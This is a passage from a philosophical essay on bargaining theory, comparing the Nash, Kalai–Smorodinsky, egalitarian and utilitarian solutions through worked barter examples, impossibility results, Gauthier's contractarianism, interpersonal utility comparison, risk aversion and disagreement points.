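The egalitarian solution satisfies a stronger condition, called strong monotonicity, under which no party loses when the options expand, even if the expansion raises someone's best possible gain. Kalai showed in 1977 that it is the only rule that combines this with symmetry, Nash's weak form of Pareto-optimality, and invariance to where each utility scale has its zero. But it violates scale invariance because its answer depends on the units of utility, as do the answers of the equal-loss and utilitarian solutions. Under the equal-loss solution, neither party loses when the options expand, provided that neither party's best possible gain changes. The utilitarian solution lacks this guarantee, but it satisfies independence.

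### Why no rule can keep every axiom

Kalai and Smorodinsky's objection to Nash rests on a pair of bargaining problems. Suppose Carla and Dan can agree on (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0) or any lottery among these, with Carla's gain listed first. Their positions are interchangeable, so the Nash solution gives each of them 0.75. Then a new deal becomes possible, worth 1 to Carla and 0.7 to Dan, and the frontier now runs straight from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7). For any gain above 0 that Carla gets, Dan can now have more than before. If she gets 0.75, for example, he can have 0.775. But the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), so Dan's gain falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

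Any rule that meets Nash's four axioms has to do this. We can add imaginary deals until the set is bounded by the straight line from (2, 0) through (1, 0.7) to (0, 1.4). Dividing Carla's numbers by 2 and Dan's by 1.4 makes this larger set symmetric, with (1, 0.7) at the middle of its frontier. By scale invariance, symmetry and Pareto-optimality, the solution is therefore (1, 0.7). By independence, it stays the same when we remove the imaginary deals. But monotonicity requires that Dan get at least the 0.75 he had before, so no rule satisfies all five axioms.

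Any four of the axioms are compatible if we take Pareto-optimality in Nash's weak form and apply monotonicity only when both parties' best possible gains stay the same.

| Axiom given up | A rule that meets the other four |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Nash |
| Independence | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
| Scale invariance | Egalitarian |
| Symmetry | One named party takes the whole gain |
| Pareto-optimality | Never make a deal |

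Hardly anyone wants the last two rules, so the choice is among the first three. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) gives a reason to drop independence that resembles Bill's earlier complaint: the axiom requires the same choice even when losing some options has greatly changed the balance of bargaining power.

There is also a reason to keep monotonicity that doesn't appeal to fairness. Under the Nash solution, Dan is better off if the new deal never becomes possible. If he can prevent it, perhaps by declining to learn some skill it requires, he will, and Carla will be left with 0.75. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both of them would get about 0.77 once the new deal was possible, so Dan would have no reason to block it. Carla can therefore prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution purely for her own sake, but only if Dan is able to block the deal. If he isn't, the Nash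 solution gives her 1, and she has no reason, given her preferences, to settle for 0.77.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution creates the same problem in other cases. Suppose Bill and Jack find one new deal, worth 24 to Bill and nothing to Jack. Every old deal is still available, but Bill's best possible gain has risen from 18 to 24, so the rule now gives him 12.97 and cuts Jack's gain from 5.28 to 4.59. Jack therefore has a reason to hide the new deal from Bill. The Nash solution stays at (12, 5) and the egalitarian solution at (6.75, 6.75). Only the egalitarian solution never gives anyone a reason to hide an opportunity, and this is possible only because it relies on comparing the two men's gains.

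### Gains and sacrifices

Equalising gains and equalising sacrifices can favour opposite sides. Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, recalls negotiating with a company 2,000 times the size of his own. The two could save $5 million on ingredients by working together, and the larger company asked for $4 million of it. It argued that money mattered less to a company that size, so it needed more dollars to gain the same utility. Nalebuff's side replied that if money mattered so little to the larger company, it could easily give up $4 million. Bill and Jack could have the same argument, since Bill gets 6.75 if they equalise gains and 13.67 if they equalise losses.

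Nash's axioms were supposed to avoid such disputes, and they do when the frontier is a straight line. If we set each party's best gain to 1, each gets half and gives up half. Nalebuff shows that each party's gain no longer matches its sacrifice when the frontier bends.

In his example, Bea wants all of a serving of broccoli and Abe wants only two thirds. Each one's utility rises in proportion to what they eat until they have had enough. If Abe had also wanted the whole serving, the two would have been interchangeable and each would have got half. That split is still possible when Abe wants less, so independence requires it.

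We can instead apply the same axioms to what each person gives up. Together they want one and two thirds servings, so they must fall short by a total of two thirds of a serving. If we add some worse options, in which Abe gives up more, the problem becomes symmetric and each should fall short by one third. Independence lets us remove the added options without changing this result, so Abe gets one third of the broccoli and Bea gets two thirds. Someone who accepts all of Nash's axioms must still decide whether to apply them to gains or to sacrifices.

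An error theorist can give a reason for choosing gains. Either party can bring about the no-deal outcome by refusing, but neither can bring about an outcome in which both get everything they want, so only the no-deal outcome gives anyone a threat. Nalebuff acknowledges this difference, but thinks that people judge an offer both by what they would get and by what they would give up. The appeal to threats is persuasive as a prediction of how people who can walk away will bargain, but it is much less helpful to an arbitrator whose decision binds both sides.

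Nalebuff's remedy is to weaken independence so that it applies only when each party's best possible gain stays the same and nobody would refuse any of the options. Without these limits, Abe gets credit for giving up broccoli he never wanted, just as the imaginary deals in Carla and Dan's case let Carla gain 2 when her real best was 1. With this change and a continuity condition, the axioms allow any point between the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the relative utilitarian one, which here means adding up utilities after setting no deal to 0 and each party's best to 1. That range is short for Bill and Jack, from (11.17, 5.28) to (12, 5), but much wider for Abe and Bea, where Bea could get anything from a third of the broccoli to 60 per cent.

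### How much inequality to accept

Three of the rules belong to a single family. For a number *a* that is zero or more, the rule picks the outcome with the largest total of

*u*^(1 − *a*) / (1 − *a*),

where *u* is a party's gain and we add the terms for all the parties. When *a* is 0, this is the plain sum, so the rule is utilitarian. When *a* is 1, the formula would divide by zero, and we replace each term with the logarithm of *u*. The sum of the logarithms is largest where the product of the gains is largest, so this is the Nash solution. As *a* grows without limit, the outcome approaches the egalitarian solution.

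The number *a* determines how much extra weight goes to the party who has gained less. If one party has gained twice as much as the other, a unit for the party who has gained less counts 2^*a* times as much as a unit for the other. At (12, 5), Bill has gained 2.4 times as much as Jack, and Bill would have to give up 3 units to give Jack one more. When *a* is 1, Jack's unit counts 2.4 times as much as one of Bill's, which isn't enough to justify the trade. When *a* is 2, it counts 5.76 times as much, so the outcome shifts in Jack's favour, to about (9.88, 5.71). When *a* is 10, the outcome is about (7.32, 6.56).

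Choosing a rule from this family means choosing how averse to inequality to be. The choice doesn't have to be exact, because any *a* from about 0.79 to 1.25 gives (12, 5), and any positive *a* up to about 0.55 gives (14, 4). But Bill wants a low *a* and Jack wants a high one, and neither has a reason of his own to accept the other's choice.

Rachmilevitch (2023) notes that the Nash point always lies on the frontier between the utilitarian and egalitarian points. The reason appears in Nash's proof, where the rescaled Nash point, (1, 1), has both equal gains and the largest sum. This makes the Nash solution look like a compromise between two moral views.

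Defenders of the Nash solution can answer that 1 is the only value of *a* available to someone who refuses to compare the two men's gains, because for any other value, a large enough change in the units of Jack's numbers would change the answer. For that person, there is no fact about whether Bill's 12 is more than Jack's 5, so there is no inequality to be averse to, and choosing 1 doesn't express a moderate aversion to it. Binmore (1988) takes this position in *Social Contract II*. He agrees with critics that the Nash solution has "no merit as an ethical concept", since ethical decisions need comparisons that Nash's axioms exclude, and he uses it only as a forecast.

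This defence is sound, but not everyone who uses the rule can make it. Someone who thinks that Bill's and Jack's gains can be compared, and who still recommends the largest product, has chosen *a* = 1 over 0 and 2. Nalebuff also reports that Claus-Jochen Haake and Cheng-Zhong Qin derived a family of this general kind by changing the axiom that governs how the division of a dollar responds to a change of scale. So someone who wants a different member of the family can find axioms that produce it.

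### Gauthier's changes of mind

Gauthier tried to show that one rule was uniquely rational. In *Morals by Agreement*, bargainers first claim the most they could get, then make concessions. A party's relative concession is the amount they give up divided by the most they could have gained. At (11.17, 5.28), Bill and Jack each concede about 38 per cent. Gauthier's principle, minimax relative concession, makes the largest relative concession as small as possible, and for two people it picks the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. In *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers*, Braybrooke (2010) describes it as the twin of a principle of equal relative advantage. The principle avoids Nalebuff's problem because two people who give up the same fraction also keep the same fraction.

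The philosopher Jean Hampton thought the argument was circular. In *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, Uzan-Milofsky (2006) reports her claim that Gauthier's talk of a contract "disguises an implicit appeal to our intuitions about fairness". People with different intuitions could imagine contractors who shared those intuitions and so reach a different principle. Gauthier replied that he defended his principle by analysing rational bargaining, and that its intuitive appeal was irrelevant. But his analysis assumed that the parties had equal bargaining power. Uzan-Milofsky objects that this assumption leaves out what makes real bargaining so unpredictable, such as differences in skill and circumstances.

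Game theorists criticised Gauthier's analysis of bargaining. Gauthier had asked whether any principles of rational bargaining apply in every context, as the principle of maximising expected utility is supposed to. Binmore argued that none do, because the bargaining problem has no determinate answer without a description of how the parties negotiate. He called Gauthier's principles idiosyncratic. Gauthier had also relied on Zeuthen's idea about which bargainer should concede next. Harsanyi had used the same idea to defend a different rule, the Nash solution, which should have been a warning.

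Gauthier gave up the argument in 1993, after hearing the economist Ariel Rubinstein speak about models that treat bargaining as a series of offers. He said that what he had written about bargaining was "simply undercut by the non-cooperative approach", which studies bargaining move by move. To keep his principle, he would have had to show that it agreed with the Nash solution in the circumstances of a social contract. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*, he moved to the Nash solution that year, and by 2013 had adopted a less formal approach that was closer to his original rule.

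The later version rests on different grounds. In *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's collected essays, Hurley explains that Gauthier came back to a principle of "maximin proportional gain", which makes the smallest proportional gain as large as possible. But he now used it to say what fairness requires, and he allowed alternatives whose outcomes were both relatively efficient and relatively fair. By then he had also stopped thinking that rational people always maximise their own utility. Gauthier's change of mind doesn't refute his earlier argument, but the reason he gave in 1993 is strong, and his return to proportional gains doesn't answer it. An error theorist could have used the 1986 principle if its proof had worked, but the later one requires a commitment to fairness from the start.

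### Choosing a rule for its axioms

Some people who use bargaining theory openly choose among its rival solutions. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, apply the theory to a machine learning problem in which one predictive model has to serve several groups of people, and greater accuracy for one group can mean less for another. They treat the groups as bargainers. The disagreement point is a crude model that ignores individual differences, for example by predicting the average for everyone. A group's best outcome is the most accurate model the researchers could fit to that group alone. They pick the model that gives the worst-served group the largest possible fraction of its achievable improvement, which is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

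In one example, the researchers predicted the incomes of workers in North Dakota from age, which was about ten times as informative for non-white workers as for white workers. The equal-loss rule achieved 82 per cent of the possible improvement for non-white workers, but made predictions for white workers worse than the crude model's (−74 per cent). This can happen because the researchers measure each group's loss relative to its own best model, even if the other group would have refused that model. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution achieved 57 per cent of the possible improvement for both groups.

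Han and colleagues prefer this rule to the Nash solution because of monotonicity. Under the Nash solution, moving to a richer class of models can make the predictions worse for some group. They prefer it to the egalitarian and equal-loss rules because of scale invariance. But they say that no criterion is best in every setting, and that the choice of rule should follow from first deciding which axioms matter for the task. On their account, someone who cares more about strong monotonicity than scale invariance should use the egalitarian solution.

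That advice makes the choice easy to inspect, but somebody still has to make it. Scale invariance also has a different basis here than it had for Bill and Jack, whose utilities have no common unit. The researchers measure both groups' errors in the same units, so they could compare the improvements directly, but they don't, because a unit of improvement may not mean as much to one group as to another. This view is reasonable, but it is a view about fairness between groups whose incomes are unequally predictable. The groups also can't bargain or walk away, so nobody can defend the result as the deal they would have insisted on.

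### When the rules agree

The choice of rule may matter little when the rules give similar answers, as they sometimes do. If the parties' positions are interchangeable, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian and equal-loss solutions are identical, and the utilitarian solution either selects the same outcome or includes it among several. If the frontier is a straight line, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions always agree, because we can rescale the problem to make it symmetric. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, calls such problems triangular and describes them as the simplest kind.

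The solutions differ only slightly when the frontier is slightly curved. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a country that wants to join it bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1, and the country wants a high tariff. If both sides are risk-neutral and their utilities run from 0 to 1, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all set the tariff at 0.5. If the country is instead risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of the tariff, the Nash solution sets it at 0.33 and the other two at 0.38. The utilitarian solution sets it at 0.25.

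With two parties, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can also diverge only so far. Both give each party at least half of its maximum possible gain, since the parties could always toss a coin to decide which of them gets their maximum. Bill therefore gets at least 9 and Jack at least 4.25, so both solutions lie on the frontier between (13.5, 4.25) and (9, 6).

Within that limit, they differ most when one party can get its best possible outcome while the other loses a moderate amount. Suppose the frontier for Carla and Dan runs straight from (0, 1) to (1, 0.5). The Nash solution gives Carla 1 and Dan 0.5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 0.67. The rules that depend on units have no such limit, and they diverge whenever one party has much more to gain than the other on the scale in use. Han and colleagues examined 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictor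 in American income data. The two groups' possible improvements were within about 25 per cent of each other in only 27 per cent of cases. In 26 per cent, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's.

So closeness helps most among people who already accept symmetry and scale invariance. If Bill and Jack both accept these and are torn between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, they only have to settle whether Jack should have a 14 per cent chance of the knife. They may well decide this isn't worth arguing about. But if Jack insists on equal gains, they are arguing about a 7 in 8 chance of the knife, and Bill's share of the gains could fall by almost half.

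## Setting the utility scale

For Bill and Jack to gain equally, somebody has to decide how many of Bill's units of utility match one of Jack's. Their preferences don't settle this. Whoever picks the bargaining rule can avoid the question by using a rule that gives the same answer in any units, such as the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Or they can fix the units, which amounts to an interpersonal comparison, and then use a rule that depends on them, such as the egalitarian or utilitarian solution.

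### How much depends on the units

If we halve every number in Bill's column, the egalitarian solution gives each man a gain of 5.4 on the new scale. In the original units, Bill's gain rises from 6.75 to 10.8 and the other man's falls from 6.75 to 5.4, because we rescaled Bill's numbers.

The utilitarian solution moves the other way. If we multiply Bill's numbers by 0.3, his losses become smaller relative to Jack's gains, and the largest sum is at (6, 7) instead of between (18, 0) and (14, 4). The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions don't move in either case.

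Pivato (2009), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, points out that people could easily manipulate the utilitarian solution by rescaling the utilities they declare. They would want to report large numbers to a utilitarian arbitrator and small ones to an egalitarian, and could do both without misstating their preferences. Pivato concludes that the plain utilitarian sum is, strictly speaking, not well defined for von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

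We could fix the units by choosing some good and assuming that it is worth the same to everyone. Economists do this with money when they add up consumer surplus, the amount by which buyers value their purchases above the price. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) shows that the result can depend on which good we choose. In its example, either one person gets a unit of a good that they value at 3 units of money, or a second person gets 2 units of money. The first option is better when we measure in money. But the second person would trade the 2 units of money only for more than one unit of the good, so the second option is better when we measure in the good.

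Bill and Jack have no money, but any of their nine goods could set the scale instead. The table shows the outcomes, in the original units, if we assume that a given good is worth the same to both men. The utilitarian column is limited to deals that neither man would refuse.

| Yardstick | Utilitarian outcome | Egalitarian outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Book | (18, 0) | (3.78, 7.56) |
| Hat | (18, 0) to (14, 4) | (6.75, 6.75) |
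| Knife | (12, 5) to (6, 7) | (13.2, 4.4) |
| Pen | (0, 8.5) | (16.36, 1.64) |

A utilitarian gives the whole gain to Bill if she measures utility in books, and to Jack if she measures it in pens. Measuring in hats gives the same relative scale as Nash's table, where both men value the hat at 2, but nothing in their preferences makes the hat a better unit than the pen.

Someone who rejects moral facts can still believe that people's gains are comparable. "A starving person gets more out of a loaf than someone who has just eaten" sounds like a claim about psychology. Economists have often been warier of such comparisons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice*, Lionel Robbins thought they were useful and necessary but normative. If he was wrong that they are normative, an error theorist could use them as ordinary facts. But the comparisons would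 have to be based on something other than choices among lotteries, and they wouldn't give Bill a reason to accept equal gains or the largest total gain.

### The comparison inside the Nash solution

A result of Lloyd Shapley's suggests that even the Nash solution involves comparing the players' utilities. *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (Shapley 1967) counts an outcome as acceptable only if we can rescale the players' utilities so that the outcome both shares the gains fairly and makes their total as large as possible. For two bargainers, this picks out the Nash solution. As Rachmilevitch puts it, the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that is both utilitarian and egalitarian in some choice of units.

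We can check this with the barter example. For each outcome, we work out how many units of Bill's utility would have to count as one unit of Jack's for that outcome to meet each standard.

| Outcome | Rate that makes the gains equal | Rates that make the sum largest |
|---|---|---|
| (14, 4) | 3.5 | 1 to 2 |
| (13, 4.5) | 2.89 | 2 |
| (12, 5) | 2.4 | 2 to 3 |
| (9, 6) | 1.5 | 3 |
| (6, 7) | 0.86 | 3 to 4 |

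As Jack's share grows, the rate that equalises the gains falls, while the rate that maximises their sum rises or stays the same. The two rates are equal only at (12, 5), where one of Jack's units counts as 2.4 of Bill's. Aumann calls such numbers "comparison weights".

So a critic can say that anyone who uses the Nash solution is comparing Bill with Jack without admitting it. Shapley would not have taken this as a criticism. In the 1988 printing of *Utility comparison and the theory of games*, he describes interpersonal comparison as a "nonbasic, derivative concept" that plays an important, sometimes hidden, role in theories of bargaining. He also thought that bargaining makes people's utilities comparable, because it forces them to decide how badly they want things.

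A good reply to the critic is that we work out the rate of 2.4 from the solution, and nobody has to believe it to apply the rule. Unlike a fact about two people, the rate can also change with the deals available to them. When Carla and Dan could choose among (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0), the rate was 1. When the deal at (1, 0.7) became available, one of Dan's units counted as 1.43 of Carla's, although neither of them had changed. The rate is more like a price, which can change after a good harvest even if everyone's tastes stay the same.

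The critic's charge also applies too widely. Every outcome on Bill and Jack's frontier, even the one that gives Bill everything, has the largest sum of utilities in some units. If that were enough to show a hidden moral judgement, every Pareto-optimal rule would contain one.

An error theorist can use the Nash solution without inconsistency, because a comparison that nobody asserts is not a moral premise. But this reply only answers the charge of inconsistency. If Bill asks why he should accept the outcome at which the two standards agree, their agreement will persuade him only if he already cares about both.

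Rachmilevitch shows that with three parties, even when the units are already fixed, the Nash solution can give someone more than either the utilitarian or the egalitarian solution would, so it isn't a blend of the two. Suppose three people can draw lots for a prize worth 10 to one of them, 5 to another and 1 to the last. The Nash solution gives each a one-in-three chance, which is worth 1.67 to the person who values the prize at 5. The egalitarian solution would give that person 0.77, and the utilitarian solution would give them nothing.

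### Why attitudes to risk affect the outcome

Scale-invariant rules still depend on each person's choices among lotteries. *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (de Clippel 2009) credits Shapley with showing that a rule for two people can't use only how each person ranks the outcomes if it depends on the outcomes only through their utilities, always picks an efficient outcome, and always gives both people something.

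To see why, suppose two people can have any pair of utilities that adds up to 1 or less. We replace the first person's utility *y* with 2*y*/(1 + *y*) and the second person's with *y*/(2 − *y*). Each person still ranks the outcomes the same way, and every pair that added up to 1 still does. The problem is numerically the same as before, so the rule has to pick the same pair of numbers. But the outcome that used to be (1/2, 1/2) is now (2/3, 1/3). The only efficient outcomes whose numbers haven't changed are the two in which one person gets everything.

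Using people's attitudes to risk avoids this problem but creates another. *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) restates Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler's 1981 result that, under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a more risk-averse party does worse against the same opponent. This is why the country that bargained with the European Union had to settle for a lower tariff when it was risk-averse.

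At the Kalai–Smorodinsky tariff of 0.38, the risk-averse country would risk losing the deal only for at least a 62 per cent chance of its ideal tariff, so on its own utility scale it has 62 per cent of what it could hope for. The European Union also has 62 per cent, because it is risk-neutral and has conceded 38 per cent of the range. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution treats these positions as equal because the country's caution makes a modest tariff count as a large gain.

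This makes sense as a prediction, since a party that dreads a breakdown will give way sooner. Rausser and Simon show that this particular fear is what matters. For any bargainer, they can construct another who is more averse to every gamble except those that might end in a breakdown or something about as bad, yet who gets better terms against every opponent. Under the Nash solution, then, a party's aversion to gambles among good outcomes has no fixed connection with how well it does.

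Risk aversion can even help a bargainer. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider risky agreements, such as a joint business venture, that might leave a party worse off than no deal. A more cautious party then needs better terms to agree at all.

An arbitrator has a harder time justifying why the more cautious party should get less. If the decision binds both sides, neither has to fear a breakdown, yet caution still lowers a party's share. The arbitrator can explain how the country's attitude to risk lowered the tariff, but this doesn't give the country a reason to accept the lower tariff.

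The effect is also an artefact if the utilities didn't come from choices among lotteries. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025) worry about mediators who have only rough estimates of the utilities of the people or AI systems they work with. In one of their examples, two agents must choose a point *x* between 0 and 1. One has utility −*x*², the other has utility −(*x* − 1)², and both get −1 if they don't agree. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both pick the midpoint. If we replace −*x*² with −*x*⁴, the first agent still ranks all the points in the same order, but the solutions move to about 0.60 and 0.62, further from 0, the point that agent likes best.

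Gupta and colleagues propose a procedure that uses only the direction in which each agent would like to move and the distance to that agent's favourite point. Changes like this one don't affect it, but it needs a common way to measure the distance between outcomes. Such a measure is reasonable if the agents are choosing a location, but it is much less clear how to measure the distance between a pen and a knife.

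### Measuring from worst to best

Relative utilitarianism fixes the units with a general rule. It sets each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1, then adds up everyone's numbers. Bill can't gain anything by rescaling his numbers, because the rule undoes the rescaling. But the rule still compares people, since it treats the step from worst to best as equally large for everyone.

Which options count when we look for the worst and the best? Peitler and Schlag prove a theorem for each of two answers. They imagine a planner who ranks options for a group and whose ranking has to meet the conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern set for one person's preferences. The planner must prefer an option if someone in the group prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, and must pay no attention to who holds which preferences. Two further conditions limit the information the planner can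 use:

- The ranking of the available options, which they call the menu, can't depend on preferences about unavailable ones.
- Removing an option from the menu can't change how the planner ranks the rest.

No ranking method meets all these conditions, for much the same reasons as in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. But Peitler and Schlag show that relaxing either limit slightly is enough. They call an option comparable if everyone is indifferent between it and some lottery over the other options, so that it doesn't extend anyone's range of utilities. If the ban on effects from removing options covers only comparable ones, the planner has to measure each person's utility from the worst option on the menu to the best. If instead the ban on using preferences about unavailable options covers only comparable ones, the planner has to measure from the worst possible option to the best, whether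 or not they are available.

Both proofs use a theorem of Harsanyi's, which implies that such a planner must maximise a weighted sum of utilities. To find the weights, we add an option for each person that is best for that person and worst for everyone else. These options differ only in who benefits, so the planner must be indifferent among them, which is possible only if the difference between worst and best gets the same weight for everyone. Since the new options don't extend anyone's range, we can remove them without changing the ranking of the original ones. The equal weights come from the requirement to ignore who is who, which has much the same role as symmetry in Nash's proof.

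Peitler and Schlag borrow an example to show why unavailable options might matter. Five children each have a thousand toys. A planner can either cure the fifth child's fatal illness or give the other four one more toy each. If we look only at these two options, we can tell only which one each child prefers, and four of the five prefer the toys. If we also consider unavailable outcomes in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy is a tiny step on their utility scales, while the cure is a huge step on the fifth child's.

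For Bill and Jack, both ways of measuring give (12, 5). But it doesn't take much to change this.

| Options that set the scale | Bill's range | Jack's range | Bill's units per unit of Jack's | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deals neither man would refuse | 0 to 18 | 0 to 8.5 | 2.12 | (12, 5) |
| All 512 divisions of the goods | −12 to 22 | −6 to 10 | 2.13 | (12, 5) |
| The 512 divisions and one outside outcome | −12 to 22 | −16 to 10 | 1.31 | (14, 4) |

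The outside outcome could be that Bill ends up with Jack's dog. Jack rates this at −16, and it falls within Bill's range. Nobody has proposed it, but counting it as possible widens Jack's range from 16 to 26, so each unit of his utility counts for less and he loses the ball. Any outcome that Jack rates below −7 would be enough to make him lose the ball, and −7 is only slightly worse than losing everything he brought to the trade.

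Measuring over the available deals avoids the problem with the dog but has a similar weakness. Suppose Bill and Jack find one new deal, worth nothing to Bill and 9.2 to Jack. Jack's best possible gain rises from 8.5 to 9.2, which is just enough to move the outcome to (14, 4). This leaves Jack worse off, even though he is the only one who wants the new deal.

Peitler and Schlag acknowledge that each method makes an explicit normative judgement about what is allowed to matter. For bargaining, they recommend setting the scale by the available options, because they think fairness there depends on what the parties can achieve. For public policy, they recommend using all possible options. They warn that a planner who could choose the context freely could justify almost any decision, so they advise using only these two methods. This limits the planner, but Jack still has no reason of his own to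 accept a scale that includes the dog.

### Can a pair of people prefer a coin toss?

Peitler and Schlag also object that neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution could come from a planner whose preferences meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Suppose an arbitrator has to give a single indivisible prize to one of two people. Both solutions require a coin toss rather than an outright award to either person. But a planner whose preferences meet those conditions can't prefer a lottery to every one of its possible results. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same feature in the barter, where it gives Jack a 14 per cent chance of the knife instead of definitely giving it to him or definitely not.

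Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, treats this as a reason to prefer relative utilitarianism, which never needs a lottery. The best-known objection comes from the economist Peter Diamond, who argued in 1967 that tossing a coin is better than handing one person the prize, because it gives both people a chance. Peitler answers that people may care about being treated evenly, but then a public toss and a secret one are different outcomes for them, and their utilities should reflect this. To test whether the toss itself has any value, we should imagine a secret one. A toss may also be useful for breaking a tie or restraining a biased arbitrator, but neither use makes the lottery better than both of its results.

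Peitler adds that the American Arbitration Association reports that it decides clearly for one party in over 94.5 per cent of its cases. This is weak evidence about bargaining, since many of those disputes may have been about who was in the right.

Peitler's answer to Diamond is persuasive if there is a single planner with preferences over the results. But Bill and Jack are two people, and each can have consistent preferences without the pair having any joint preferences. If Jack expects Bill to get the prize, he has a selfish reason to ask for a toss, secret or not. An error theorist can therefore accept expected utility theory for Bill and Jack individually without applying it to their compromise.

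### What utilities leave out

All the rules so far use only utilities, and the economist John Roemer thinks this is too little information for judging justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the objection with a prize that only one of two people can win. If the prize is one dollar whoever wins, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both select a fifty-fifty lottery. They select the same lottery if the prize is one dollar for one person and ten dollars for the other, because both solutions treat the bigger prize as only a change of units.

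In Roemer's own version, one person can win a silver dollar and the other a Rolls-Royce. Roemer thinks the person who can win only the dollar should obviously get a much better chance of winning. In *Justice for the symbolically inclined* (1996), a review of Roemer's book for Times Higher Education, the political scientist Brian Barry is less sure. The person with the dollar prize has little to lose if the talks fail, but also little to gain by holding out. Barry suspects the example is too peculiar for us to trust our intuitions about it. De Clippel would let the other person have the car, because giving someone a free Rolls-Royce is worth more than a dollar.

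Other examples don't depend on such an odd choice. Utilities don't show whether a food is essential to someone's nutrition or merely nice to eat. People take this difference seriously when surveys ask them to divide things. Utilities also don't show whose rights an outcome violates. For example, Barry reports Roemer's point that a majority might prefer an outcome in which an ethnic minority is killed.

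The assumption that only utilities matter is doubtful even as part of a prediction. de Clippel describes five situations with the same feasible set of utilities. In one, two risk-neutral people divide money on equal terms. In another, one person can get up to sixteen dollars and the other up to four. In a third, two people with different tastes divide four apples and four bananas. An even split seems a natural prediction for the first pair, but de Clippel sees no straightforward argument that the other pairs must reach an agreement with the same utilities.

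De Clippel therefore restates Nash's axioms in terms of goods and preferences, and adds an axiom that preferences about things not on offer must not affect the outcome. These axioms and some technical conditions yield the Nash solution. The new axiom is easier to understand than the restriction to utilities, but it still excludes some reasonable rules.

One such rule gives both people deals that they value at the same amount of cash, and makes that amount as large as possible. If both are risk-neutral, the person who can win only one dollar gets a 10 in 11 chance of winning and the person who can win ten dollars gets a 1 in 11 chance, so each chance is worth about 91 cents. This is close to what Roemer wanted. But the rule measures value in cash, and when there are several goods, the result depends on which bundle of goods we use as the measure instead.

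If utilities aren't enough, we need some way to decide which other facts matter. T. M. Scanlon takes up this problem in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (1986), a reply to Roemer. Roemer had tried to show that people who want to equalise resources are committed to equalising welfare. Scanlon objects that Roemer's axioms already assume this. One axiom requires the same division of the remaining goods whenever the effects on utility are the same, even if the goods are completely different.

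Scanlon agrees with Roemer that a theory of justice has to consider which goods people are dividing, but he thinks it would be arbitrary to start with an undefended list of important goods. The defence has to appeal to interests that people share despite their different preferences, such as food, shelter, education and the freedom to practise a religion. These interests matter as more than sources of utility, and a strong preference for something is not in itself much of an argument for getting it. A fair society would protect everyone's freedom of worship, but Scanlon finds it odd to think that it should compensate believers whose religion makes them feel guilty.

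An error theorist can accept many of the facts on Scanlon's list, such as that nearly everyone wants food and shelter. But Scanlon uses those facts to support claims of justice, which an error theorist can't do. Roemer's objection is weaker against an error theorist, who makes no judgements of justice and so doesn't need the information that such judgements require.

But leaving that information out can still affect the parties. Suppose Jack needs food and Bill merely enjoys it. Under a scale-invariant rule, multiplying all of Jack's utilities by ten to reflect his need changes nothing. His need can affect the outcome only through his attitude to risk, and if it makes him more afraid of leaving without a deal, he will usually get less.

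## Fixing the baseline and the parties

What Jack gets also depends on what would happen without a deal (the disagreement point) and on who else has a say. The axioms apply only after somebody has settled both. No axiom implies that the book belongs to Bill, or that only two people are bargaining.

Suppose that Jack has borrowed Bill's book and would keep it if the talks failed. He would then be 4 better off than before and Bill 2 worse off, so the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (−2, 4). The possible deals are the same, but measured from the new baseline, (12, 5) gives Bill a gain of 14 and Jack a gain of only 1, and the Nash outcome moves to about (6.5, 6.83). Jack ends up with the book at either outcome, but at the new one he doesn't have to give up anything in exchange for it, so he also gets an 11 in 12 chance of the knife.

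Or suppose nobody has borrowed anything, but Jack lives with his sister Joan, who uses everything he owns and values every trade exactly as he does. If the deal needs her consent too, the Nash solution multiplies three gains instead of two. Jack's gain in effect counts twice, as it would in a weighted Nash solution, and the outcome moves to (9, 6).

| Solution | Bill and Jack, baseline (0, 0) | Jack would keep the book | Joan's consent also needed |
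|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (12, 5) | (6.5, 6.83) | (9, 6) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (11.17, 5.28) | (6.77, 6.74) | (11.17, 5.28) |
| Egalitarian | (6.75, 6.75) | (2, 8) | (6.75, 6.75) |
| Utilitarian, limited to deals nobody would refuse | (18, 0) to (14, 4) | (14, 4) | (14, 4) to (12, 5) |

Under the Nash solution, Bill loses more from moving the baseline than he did from the switch from the Nash to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Joan makes no difference to the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, which require only that everyone gain the same fraction or the same amount, respectively.

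### What the parties have now

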